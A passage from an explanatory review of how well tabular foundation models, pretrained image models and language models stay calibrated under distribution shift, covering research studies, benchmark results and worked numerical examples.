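| Transport | Change in loss because real tasks occur in different proportions | −3.4 |
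| Off-support | Loss on tasks the prior excludes, compared with the closest permitted task | 4.6 |
| Total | | 16.0 |

The transport term is negative because a forecast of 17% is fairly good for hospitals with a 20% rate, and these are more common in reality than in the simulator. The off-support term is positive because the closest permitted rate, 20%, is nearer to 30% than the forecast of 17% is. A network that forecast 30% at the excluded hospitals would have an off-support term of −5.6, which would cancel the coverage term. The transformers trained on wide caps in the previous section generalised beyond their prior in this way.

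The coverage term depends only on how inputs relate to outcomes. Data from a hospital with unusually old patients doesn't increase it if age affects risk in a way the simulator can produce. The off-support term also includes familiar tasks whose datasets have more or fewer rows than any the simulator generated.

Pretraining directly reduces only the amortization term. More data from the new task reduces the context error, but the other three terms depend on how the simulator relates to reality. Hülskamp and colleagues define those three terms but don't measure them, and they describe quantifying them as an open problem. Other researchers have tried to score simulators by how closely the simulated datasets resemble real ones, with limited success.

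### How closely does a network match its own prior?

Measuring the amortization error requires the exact Bayesian forecast, which nobody can compute for the simulators that generate current models' training data. The likelihood has no usable formula because the simulators' graphs contain hidden nodes and some simulators discard datasets that fail a filter.

Hülskamp and colleagues therefore trained networks with the same design as TabICLv2, a recent tabular model, on a simpler prior. In each task, a small random neural network computed the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from the inputs. For the reference, they drew samples from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, with 24 separate chains for each test task.

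The PFN's log loss was close to the reference for contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the remaining error with 64 rows of context, and for over 80% with 1,024 or more rows. These inputs were near the boundary between the two classes. With 4,096 rows, the PFN's forecast was outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs.

With at least 64 rows of context, neither the PFN nor the reference was nevertheless noticeably overconfident or underconfident overall. A PFN can therefore be calibrated on average over its prior and still differ from the Bayesian forecast on particular inputs.

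The researchers then multiplied the test inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 without changing the relation between inputs and outcomes. An exact Bayesian forecaster could use the same posterior as before, because in this prior the inputs alone contain no information about that relation. For every context of at least 64 rows, the PFN's log loss moved further from the reference as the inputs became more extreme. So covariate shift can cause errors when a network approximates the posterior, even if the prior remains suitable.

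### Networks that disagree

For production models without a Bayesian reference, Hülskamp and colleagues compared networks that differed only in random seed and simulated training data. If two networks give different probabilities for the same case, at least one differs from the Bayesian answer.

As the number of simulated pretraining datasets grew, the networks' average loss fell roughly in inverse proportion, as expected. But their disagreement on real datasets levelled off after about 10,000 simulated datasets. Over the rest of the tested range, the share of cases in which two small TabICLv2 networks predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. In a separate comparison, making the networks six times larger reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

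Hülskamp and colleagues think the remaining disagreement mainly concerns inputs that are rare under the prior. Such inputs barely affect the training loss, like the hospital with 9 cases in 10 patients in the previous section.

Averaging the networks' forecasts removes some of this error. If two networks assign probabilities of 60% and 90% to the outcome that occurs, their log losses average 0.308, while the averaged forecast of 75% has a log loss of 0.288. As with the PAC-Bayes posteriors, the averaged forecast's log loss can't exceed the networks' average log loss, even on a task outside the prior's support.

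Ensembles of small networks improved the log loss on 30 real datasets by 1.7% to 3.1%. Ensembling eight full-size networks, each trained on almost 10 million simulated datasets, improved it by about 0.8% on 170 classification datasets. This gain stayed about the same through three stages of training, although the individual networks kept improving.

Networks trained on the same simulator share any mistake in its prior, so combining them in an ensemble can't remove the resulting errors. Averaging also makes forecasts less extreme, which corrects overconfident networks but can make well-calibrated ones underconfident, even if the log loss improves.

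### Calibration on 241 real datasets

*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on real data. It tested 11 tabular foundation models and several conventional methods on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets. It split each dataset in half five times, using one half as context and the other for testing. Seven of the foundation models provided full forecast distributions for regression.

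In the table, the coverage error for 90% intervals is the gap between 90% and the coverage over all test rows, plus the gap between 90% and the coverage in the worst region of the inputs. The figures are medians across datasets, in percentage points. BART is a Bayesian method based on decision trees, XGBoost is a popular method also based on decision trees, and RealMLP is a neural network.

| Method | ECE, classification | Coverage error, regression |
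|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| TabICLv2 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Causilo | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| BART | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 2.9 | 23.7 |

The foundation models' 90% intervals typically covered close to 90% of all test rows and were narrower than BART's. Zhao and colleagues measured each dataset separately, which is more informative than averaging coverage over many tasks. But on a quarter of the regression datasets, the combined coverage error was above 7.5 to 9.2 points, depending on the foundation model.

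To find the worst region, the researchers divided the rows by one input at a time, for example into age groups. They used half of the test rows to pick the group with the lowest coverage and the other half to measure coverage there. Because the rows were separate, chance misses that led to a group's selection could not also lower its measured coverage. For every method, typical coverage was lower in this group than over all test rows, though the difference was small for the three foundation models in the table.

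Each region was defined by a single input and had to contain at least a fifth of the rows used in the search. The test could therefore detect poor coverage for the oldest fifth of patients, but not specifically for older diabetic patients taking a certain drug.

Chance also accounts for part of the coverage errors. A dataset with 200 rows, the minimum for most of the benchmark, leaves 50 rows to measure overall coverage and about ten for the worst region. With so few rows, even perfectly calibrated intervals would have an expected combined error of about 10 points, compared with under 2 points for the largest datasets.

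Zhao and colleagues then tried to predict each dataset's results from 59 of its characteristics, such as the number of rows, the skewness of the inputs and how strongly the inputs relate to the outcome. These characteristics helped to predict the models' accuracy but hardly helped to predict their coverage errors. A model's accuracy on a regression task was also an unreliable guide to its calibration. An analyst therefore can't easily tell from a new dataset's general characteristics whether the intervals will be reliable, although some of the unpredictability must be due to chance.

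Coverage errors were larger when data were scarce, and were most strongly associated with the number of rows and the number of rows per input. This fits the expectation that errors in the prior matter most for small tasks. But the benchmark splits each dataset in half, so small datasets also have few test rows, and chance alone would make their measured errors larger.

Poor calibration was easier to predict in classification, where ECE tended to be higher the more often neighbouring rows belonged to different classes (rank correlation 0.64).

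The benchmark also tested the ensembles that these models use by default. Unlike the ensembles of Hülskamp and colleagues, they typically run the same pretrained network on differently processed versions of the data. Going from one to 32 members improved median accuracy for all 11 classification models, but a class-by-class version of ECE for only five. These ensembles can't correct the network's errors from pretraining. Conformal correction, which a later section covers, did not reliably fix the worst regions either.

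### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A model's prediction intervals can have good coverage even when its confidence intervals don't. Suppose a hospital wants to forecast how long patients with certain characteristics will stay. A prediction interval should contain the stay of one new patient, while a confidence interval should contain the average stay for such patients, which is the value of the regression function.

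If individual stays vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3 days, and the estimated average has a standard error of 0.5 days, the 95% prediction interval extends about 6 days on each side of the estimate and the 95% confidence interval about 1 day. The prediction interval will almost always contain the true average, but the confidence interval will contain only about 25% of individual stays. With unlimited data, the confidence interval shrinks to zero width, while the prediction interval still extends 5.9 days on each side.

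PFNs output the distribution of a new outcome, so they provide prediction intervals directly. In *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to get confidence intervals from TabPFN-v3 on simulated outcomes, for which they knew the true regression function. The table shows results at a nominal 95% level for data generators used to train their own method, TabCon, and for generators held out from its training. The generators differ in scale, so interval lengths are comparable only within a column.

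| Method | Coverage, familiar | Length, familiar | Coverage, held out | Length, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v3 prediction interval | 97.9% | 4.03 | 97.0% | 2.18 |
| Bootstrap | 59.4% | 0.92 | 68.2% | 0.81 |
| Martingale posterior | 93.7% | 3.96 | 93.5% | 2.07 |
| TabCon | 95.5% | 2.68 | 95.3% | 1.93 |

Ye and colleagues describe the prediction intervals as intervals for the regression function, but their appendix defines coverage in terms of the actual outcome. The results fit the first description better. In a test with very noisy outcomes, coverage was 99.9%, as expected if a wide interval only has to contain the average.

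Another test had almost no noise, so the outcome and the average were practically the same. Coverage was 98.0%, so the intervals were somewhat too wide on either definition. Hülskamp and colleagues found a similar problem in low-noise tasks, where the PFN's estimates were worse than the Bayesian reference's and its forecasts were wider to compensate.

The bootstrap draws rows from the dataset with replacement and re-estimates the regression function, here 50 times. Ye and colleagues suggest that the bootstrap fails because TabPFN's estimates depend on the data in a highly non-linear way. Shrinkage towards the prior may also contribute, because the bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies between samples but not how far the prior has moved it from the true value. In the normal model from earlier, a bootstrap interval around the shrunken estimate would have average coverage of 83% if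 the task's own data had a weight of 0.5, and 62% if the weight were 0.2.

### Simulating the missing patients

Martingale posteriors use a PFN's forecasts to recover its uncertainty about the task, which a single forecast doesn't show. The invented hospital's forecast of 14% is based on 7 cases in 50 patients, counting the prior's imaginary ones. It would also be 14% with 700 cases in 5,000 patients, though the hospital's rate would then be known much more precisely. Another patient would change the forecast less in the second case, and the method uses this difference. Starting from the real data, the analyst draws an outcome for the next patient from the current forecast, adds it to the context, and repeats this until the forecast hardly changes. The final forecast is one draw of the hospital's rate, and the spread of these draws over many repetitions represents the uncertainty about that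 rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is essentially the method that Aswadi and colleagues used to recover a transformer's implicit posterior.

With the beta prior, this gives exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule, and so the same interval of about 6% to 25%. The sequences have to be long because after 50 simulated patients, the standard deviation of the forecasts is only 71% of its final value.

When a dataset has inputs, each simulated patient also needs values for them, such as an age and test results. One version of the method resamples these values from the existing rows.

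Ye and colleagues used Nagler and Rügamer's approximate version, simulating 50 sequences of 50 observations each. Its coverage was slightly too low in the two standard settings but too high in others, including 98.2% on a benchmark with real inputs and simulated outcomes. The method can recover only the uncertainty implied by the forecasts, so with an exact PFN, any error in the prior would also be in its uncertainty estimates.

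TabCon learns the uncertainty directly from simulated tasks, where the regression function is known and the error of TabPFN-v3's estimate can be computed. Ye and colleagues trained three components to forecast the distribution of this error. One was trained on all kinds of simulated tasks, one mainly on tasks where the resulting intervals' coverage was too low, and one mainly on tasks where it was too high. Another network selects and weights two of the components for each dataset. Its training rewarded short intervals and penalised coverage that was too high or, more heavily, too low.

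This method also learns calibration from earlier tasks, so its correction is only as general as those tasks. Coverage on the 13 datasets with real inputs averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92% to 99%. The paper reports that coverage tended to be low on some datasets with complex inputs, such as protein measurements.

### When the inputs give away the task

PFNs can also use the distribution of the inputs to infer how inputs relate to outcomes, which an analyst might not expect. In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) call a prior separable if that distribution is independent of the relation between inputs and outcomes. They point out that common simulated priors are not separable. In a structural causal model, for example, one random graph produces both the inputs and the relation, so the inputs contain information about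 the relation.

Combining simulators can have the same effect. TabICL, for example, draws 70% of its simulated tasks from models based on neural networks and 30% from models based on decision trees. If the two kinds of model differ in both their inputs and their relations, the inputs alone help identify which kind produced a dataset.

Suppose a simulator produces two equally common types of hospital. In one, 80% of patients are old and everyone has a 30% risk of kidney injury. In the other, 20% are old and everyone has a 10% risk. Age has no effect on risk within either type, but it is evidence about which type of hospital a patient is in. So before any other data arrive, the correct Bayesian forecast is 26% for an old patient and 14% for a young one. An analyst could easily conclude from these forecasts that age itself raises the risk.

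This effect disappears with enough data if the prior contains the true task. If it doesn't, the tie can make predictions worse even with unlimited data. The posterior settles on the task the prior allows that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a whole dataset, this divergence is the sum of one part for the inputs and another for the outcomes given the inputs, so the posterior can settle on a task that fits the inputs well and the outcomes badly.

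In the example, suppose 80% of a real hospital's patients are old but the risk is only 10%. The hospital's divergence from the high-risk type is 0 for the inputs and 0.12 for the outcomes, and its divergence from the low-risk type is 0.83 for the inputs and 0 for the outcomes. After ten patients, the odds are typically about 1,300 to one in favour of the high-risk type, and they continue to grow. The forecast approaches 30%, three times the true risk, even though the prior contains a type with the correct 10% risk.

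A separable prior built from the same components would also allow a hospital with many old patients and low risk, and the posterior would concentrate on it. Kobialka and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a separable prior always leads to the best available fit to the outcomes in the limit, while the loss from a non-separable prior can be arbitrarily large. They don't know whether production models have this problem. To find out, researchers would have to retrain a full-scale model on a separable version of its prior.

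Linking inputs to outcomes in the synthetic tasks can also help if real data have similar links. Kobialka and colleagues trained a version of TabICL to use extra unlabelled rows, which improved its accuracy on real datasets with few labelled rows by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

The tie between the inputs and the relation also complicates some methods for checking uncertainty. With a non-separable prior, even exact Bayesian forecasts can drift when simulated rows are added with inputs chosen from outside the model. A PFN can therefore fail the martingale test even if it has no approximation error, and a martingale posterior built from its forecasts may be off-centre. The Bayesian reference of Hülskamp and colleagues is unaffected because their simpler prior generated the inputs and the relation independently.

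### How novel are the test tasks?

Every dataset in TabReliBench is real, but Zhao and colleagues chose datasets that suit these models. Beyond the 51 datasets from TabArena, an established benchmark, they added only datasets with at most 500 columns and, for classification, two to ten classes. They left out time series, survival data and other tasks in which the rows are not independent draws from one process. Because the splits are random, the context and test rows come from the same population. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what happens when the population changes, as it might if a hospital changed its admission policy after collecting its data.

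Developers have also had years to adjust their simulators to public datasets. Some of the leading models ranked in a different order on Zhao and colleagues' benchmark than on TabArena, and Zhao and colleagues mention overfitting to particular benchmarks as one possible reason. For these models, another public dataset may be more like a new sample from a familiar task distribution than a novel task.

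The held-out generators in the TabCon comparison produce functions from random waves, neural networks and Gaussian processes, none of which were used to train TabCon. But TabPFN-v3, which supplies TabCon's point estimates, may have been pretrained on similar functions, because neural networks and Gaussian processes are standard ingredients of PFN priors. The benchmark with real inputs adds realistic covariate shift, but its outcomes still come from simulated functions.

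In their test furthest from the prior, Hülskamp and colleagues compared the disagreement among eight full-size networks on two groups of real datasets. The familiar group had 30 datasets within the simulator's range. Of the 38 datasets in the unfamiliar group, 33 had more inputs, rows or classes than the simulator produced, and 18 were split by time or by group, so the test rows could differ systematically from the context. The median divergence among the networks' forecasts was about four times higher in the unfamiliar group.

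Most of these datasets are unusual in size, so they don't show how the networks would handle an unfamiliar mechanism. The comparison also measured disagreement between networks instead of calibration. On the typical dataset in the second group, two networks predicted different classes for only about 2% of cases, compared with 1% in the familiar group. They may have agreed on the other 98% because their predictions were right, or because all eight networks had learned the same mistake from the same simulator.

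## Do pretrained image and language models stay calibrated under shift?

Pretraining usually improves the calibration of image models on shifted images, and language models are often well calibrated on ordinary questions before fine-tuning. Neither advantage carries over reliably to new tasks. A model's calibration on familiar data is also a poor predictor of its calibration under shift.

### Where the prior comes from

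A pretrained image model's prior is in the weights it learned from a large collection of general images. Developers of pretrained image and language models don't write down a distribution over tasks. To apply an image model to a new task, users either fine-tune all the weights or keep them fixed and train a small classifier on the network's internal features. Like the starting weights in MAML, pretrained weights make some solutions easy to reach with little data. Keeping the weights fixed also rules out some solutions, because the classifier can't use differences between images that the features don't record.

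A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. These probabilities serve as a posterior predictive distribution whose prior comes from the pretraining text. The coherence tests described earlier can't show whether these probabilities match observed frequencies, so the studies below compare them with the correct answers.

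Most image studies change the images but keep the classes, for example by adding fog to photographs. They mainly test covariate shift, so they provide only indirect evidence about novel tasks.

Earlier studies found that neural networks are overconfident and that shift makes this worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) attributes this finding to Guo and colleagues (2017) and Ovadia and colleagues (2019), among others. Guo and colleagues also popularised temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Analysts choose the constant using held-out labelled data, and a constant above 1 makes every forecast less confident. Ovadia and colleagues found that this correction often failed under even moderate shift.

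### How underconfidence can look like robustness

Hekler and colleagues compared three recent image networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Swin Transformer and Vision Transformer). On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the recent networks were more accurate but less well calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the Vision Transformer. Unexpectedly, the recent networks' confidence was too low.

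The researchers then applied 19 types of corruption, such as fog, blur and image compression, at five levels of severity. Every network lost accuracy as the corruption got worse. The older networks' ECE rose, as in earlier studies, but the recent networks' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected with ImageNet's original procedure, ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ImageNet for the recent networks and 1.6 to 5.1 points higher for the older ones.

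Hekler and colleagues explain this by noting that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. The table illustrates the effect for an invented classifier. The last two columns show the results after temperature scaling raises its average confidence by nine points, the right amount for familiar images.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Confidence, rescaled | Gap, rescaled |
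|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Moderate shift | 75% | 72% | −3 | 81% | +6 |
| Severe shift | 60% | 66% | +6 | 75% | +15 |

If all bins err in the same direction, ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Without rescaling, the classifier's ECE falls from 9% to 3% under a moderate shift because it starts out underconfident, and its accuracy drops by 11 points while its confidence drops by only 5. An older network's confidence also falls too little under shift, but it doesn't start out underconfident. Correcting the classifier's confidence on familiar images removes its initial underconfidence, so the same weakness then shows up as overconfidence under shift.

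Temperature scaling increased EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 1.8 points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the fifth, compared with no scaling. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling reduced ECE on ImageNet from 9.4% to 1.6%, and post-hoc corrections also helped on ImageNet-V2. But post-hoc corrections made ConvNeXt's calibration worse on ImageNet-A, a much harder set of photographs.

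A fairer measure of robustness is how much the gap between confidence and accuracy changes under shift. The recent networks still did better on this measure, because their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy than the older networks' did. Their ECE after post-hoc correction also stayed lower under severe shifts. The improvement is therefore partly real, but the fall in ECE exaggerates it. The ImageNet-A results exaggerate it further in the comparison with the study's ResNet-50, because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

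The study doesn't establish why the recent networks are underconfident. Pretraining on a larger set of images can't be the whole reason, because the Vision Transformer was also pretrained on a larger set.

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the networks on four medical image datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasounds to about 109,000 retinal scans. This is closer to a new task because both the images and the classes change. When they corrupted the images in the skin lesion dataset, ECE rose as accuracy fell for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet comes from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from the networks' design. ConvNeXt was still the most accurate and best calibrated of the four networks on corrupted skin images, so some of its advantage carried over.

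### Is more relevant pretraining better?

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested natural shifts instead of artificial corruptions. Their eight tasks included assessing breast density on mammograms from a different scanner and classifying tissue samples prepared with a different staining protocol. In some tasks, class proportions also changed. They trained 420 models, some from random weights and others from foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of images.

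The models fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images. A further experiment indicated that the gain came from pretraining rather than from the networks' larger size. This is the best evidence that a prior learned from other images improves calibration under realistic shifts, although every model also had labelled training data for its task.

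Improving calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones. For models trained from random weights, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident forecasts halved ECE under shift on two of the datasets, but increased ECE on familiar images on several datasets. Adding photographs of unrelated textures to the data used for temperature scaling led to a similar trade-off, probably because both methods lower confidence in general. In the table above, lowering confidence by six points would remove the rescaled classifier's overconfidence under a moderate shift but make it underconfident by six points on familiar images.

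*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found that, for satellite and aerial images, pretraining on images from the same domain did not help more than pretraining on general photographs. The researchers compared eight networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images with seven pretrained on general photographs. They kept the networks' weights fixed and trained the same kind of simple classifier on each network's features. The test images came from four datasets, with cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added at five levels of severity.

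| Average over four datasets | Satellite pretraining | General pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| ECE, clean images | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| ECE, cloud at level 3 | 40.0% | 24.1% |
| ECE, cloud at level 3, after temperature scaling | 40.3% | 25.1% |

On clean images, the two groups were nearly the same. Under corruption, the satellite group had a higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of type and severity, and it erred toward overconfidence. The extra colour bands that some satellite networks use did not cause the difference. On the two datasets where every network received the same three bands, ECE under level-3 cloud was still 44% for the satellite group and 25% for the general one.

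Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite networks kept almost the same confidence because their features changed less when the images were corrupted, so the classifier received almost the same input. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged arrangement of the features, the satellite group averaged about 0.82 under corruption and the general group about 0.61. In about 14% of the satellite group's predictions, the features changed a lot and the network was highly confident but wrong, compared with 6% for the general group.

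One satellite network, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all. The groups also differed in design, size and training procedure. For example, training on general photographs often includes artificially blurred images, which may have prepared those networks for some of the corruptions. The study therefore shows that pretraining on the right domain doesn't guarantee better calibration under shift, but it doesn't show that such pretraining caused the overconfidence.

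These results are compatible with those of Roschewitz and colleagues, because that study compared pretraining with no pretraining, while Lehmann and colleagues compared two kinds of pretraining. A baseline with random, untrained features was the worst calibrated under the heaviest cloud. One study also fine-tuned its networks, which changes the features, while the other trained a classifier on fixed features.

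Calibration on clean images would have been almost useless for choosing a network that is well calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked all 16 networks by ECE on clean images and again under level-3 cloud. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Cutting the labelled training data from 75% to 1% of what was available left the order by accuracy fairly similar (a rank correlation of about 0.74) but changed the order by ECE much more (0.28). Calibration was worst with the least data.

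### The scale of confidence on a new task

Some image models, such as CLIP, can attempt a task without any labelled examples. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class and picking the most similar description. Such a task is a much stronger test of the prior than classifying corrupted photographs, because the classes can be new.

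The similarities have no natural scale for conversion to probabilities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the right description and 0.20 with each of nine others. Applying a softmax to these numbers gives the right class a probability of 10.9%, hardly more than the 10% from guessing. Multiplying them by 100 first gives it 99.96%. Both versions predict the same class for every image, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

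In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), CLIP's raw image-text similarities produced nearly uniform probabilities on several datasets, even for images that CLIP classified correctly. CLIP's predictions are much more confident in normal use because it multiplies the similarities by a constant learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues point out that a suitable constant depends on the dataset, and that one chosen with labelled data from elsewhere often fails under shift.

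Labelled data from the new task can help calibrate a model, but long training can worsen its calibration again. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked calibration during training and fine-tuning. For a ResNet-50 learning to classify small photographs, ECE on held-out images was lowest after 60 of 200 passes through the data, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 on science exam questions. The held-out data came from the same task as the training data, so calibration worsened without any shift.

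### Language models before and after post-training

A base language model has only been pretrained. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier evidence, including OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, that base models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training harmed their calibration even when it improved accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had studied calibration on such questions in 2022.

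Multiple-choice questions are convenient because the probability of a single token, such as "B", is the probability of the whole answer. For open questions, a model can express the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence as follows:

1. They gave the model five worked examples and a question, and sampled 50 answers.
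2. They grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".
3. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was correct.

They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all the tests, including on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier models. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

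Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose a base model answers a group of two-choice questions with 70% confidence but gets only 60% right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its log loss by about 0.023 per question. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, as long as the network can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

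Rewarding correct answers can make a calibrated model overconfident. Such a model might assign probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible answers to a question. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it is right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. Training for correctness therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

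Three versions of Mistral 7B support this account. The base version and a version fine-tuned to predict example answers, both trained on log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with a different loss to favour the better of two answers, had much worse calibration.

Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration, making base models underconfident on maths problems. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the sampled answers. This fits the explanation too, because a model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

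The theory only covers questions like those in the pretraining data. As with the transformers trained on simulated tasks, rare kinds of question barely affect the training loss, so pretraining does little to correct the model's probabilities for them. All four test sets contained familiar kinds of question, so the good results for base models don't show that they are calibrated on novel tasks.

Post-training can also make confidence depend on irrelevant details. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording a question changed a post-trained version of Llama 2's answers more than the base version's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

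### Asking for a probability

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model to state a probability in its answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that for models trained on human ratings, these stated probabilities can be more reliable than the token probabilities. Users can also get them when a company doesn't share token probabilities.

Stated probabilities are still too high on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 widely used models, which were most overconfident on difficult tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model would show this pattern if its stated confidence varied less between tasks than its accuracy did. For example, if accuracy ranges from 30% to 95% and stated confidence only from 70% to 90%, the model is overconfident by 40 points on the hardest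 task and underconfident by 5 on the easiest. Novel tasks are often difficult, so overconfidence is a particular concern for them.

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities by rewarding it for calibration. The reward is 1 − (p − c)², where p is the stated probability and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the average reward is highest when p is 0.6. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR) adds this reward to the usual one for correct answers.

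*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) extends this by asking for two probabilities. The model states the first before reasoning, and training compares it with the share of several attempts at the question that succeed. The model states the second after answering, and training compares it with whether that answer was right. The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They then tested the second probability on new maths problems and on kinds of question absent from this training, namely difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA) and factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA).

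| ECE of stated confidence | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, rewarded for correctness only | 21.1% | 60.9% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7 billion, RLCR | 9.2% | 14.9% | 16.1% | 54.6% |
| 7 billion, CALIBER | 2.8% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 29.6% |
| 30 billion, rewarded for correctness only | 16.2% | 40.0% | 41.8% | 94.2% |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 2.9% | 13.0% | 14.4% | 43.7% |
| 30 billion, CALIBER | 2.2% | 2.5% | 11.1% | 39.9% |

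Training for calibration on maths clearly helped on the other tasks. Without it, the larger model stated a confidence of about 99% on SimpleQA but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. But the ECE of the CALIBER models was about three or more times as high on the other tasks as on maths, except for the larger model on GPQA.

The larger CALIBER model's calibration did not fully transfer to SimpleQA. The model was right on 82% of the maths problems and 5% of the SimpleQA questions, but its average stated confidence fell only from about 80% to about 45%. Like a shrunken estimate, its confidence moved in the right direction but stayed too close to the value that suited the earlier tasks.

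One method in the same study trained the larger model to give a single probability before answering. Its ECE on maths was 2.3%, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its results closely match those of a model that always gives 80% confidence. The trained model got 83% of the maths problems right, so 80% was nearly correct there. On GPQA and TriviaQA, it was right about 62% of the time and its ECE was 18% to 19%. On SimpleQA, it was right 5% of the time and its ECE was 76%. A low ECE on the training task may show only that the model has learned its average accuracy on that task.

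Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, comparing the first probability with the individual answer and the second with the success rate. For the smaller model, this made little difference on maths (an ECE of 2.4%, against 2.8%) but raised ECE on SimpleQA from 29.6% to 52.9%. As with the satellite images, two versions that performed similarly on familiar data performed very differently on other data.

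### What makes learned confidence transfer?

The same training method can transfer well in one study and badly in another. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), RLCR training on maths gave an ECE of 35.4% on factual questions. In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's ECE was 14% to 16% on TriviaQA but 44% to 55% on SimpleQA. The studies used different models and questions, so their figures can't be used to rank methods across papers.

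*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* proposes training a separate companion to estimate confidence, instead of changing how the model answers. On the same transfer from maths to factual questions, the companion's ECE was 10.4%, compared with 17.6% for a correction applied after training. Its advantage over the other methods was larger on the new domain than on maths. The companion also worked on other versions of the language model, with an ECE of 9.2% to 11.9%, but that test changed the model rather than the task.

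Other researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to estimate confidence from a language model's internal activity. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in the same domain, especially within maths, but inconsistently between domains, such as from factual questions to maths.

*BaseCal* (2026), which uses signals from a base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, reports a more favourable result. Moving the correction between four datasets changed average ECE by only 0.05 percentage points. But all four contain questions answered from general knowledge or a passage of text, so this tests transfer to new datasets more than to new kinds of task. It probably helps that the method doesn't use correct answers in training. A correction fitted to correct answers failed in the same test because it had adapted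 to the accuracy on one dataset, which differed from the accuracy on the others.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains one correction on many combinations of language models and classification tasks, so the correction learns a prior over miscalibration. The study represents each combination by its average confidence and accuracy as the number of examples in the prompt grows. The correction should work on a new combination that falls within the region the training combinations cover. Three language models and ten datasets gave adequate coverage of the new combinations in the study. But an analyst needs correct answers from the new task to calculate accuracy and check whether the new combination is covered.

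### Questions without known answers

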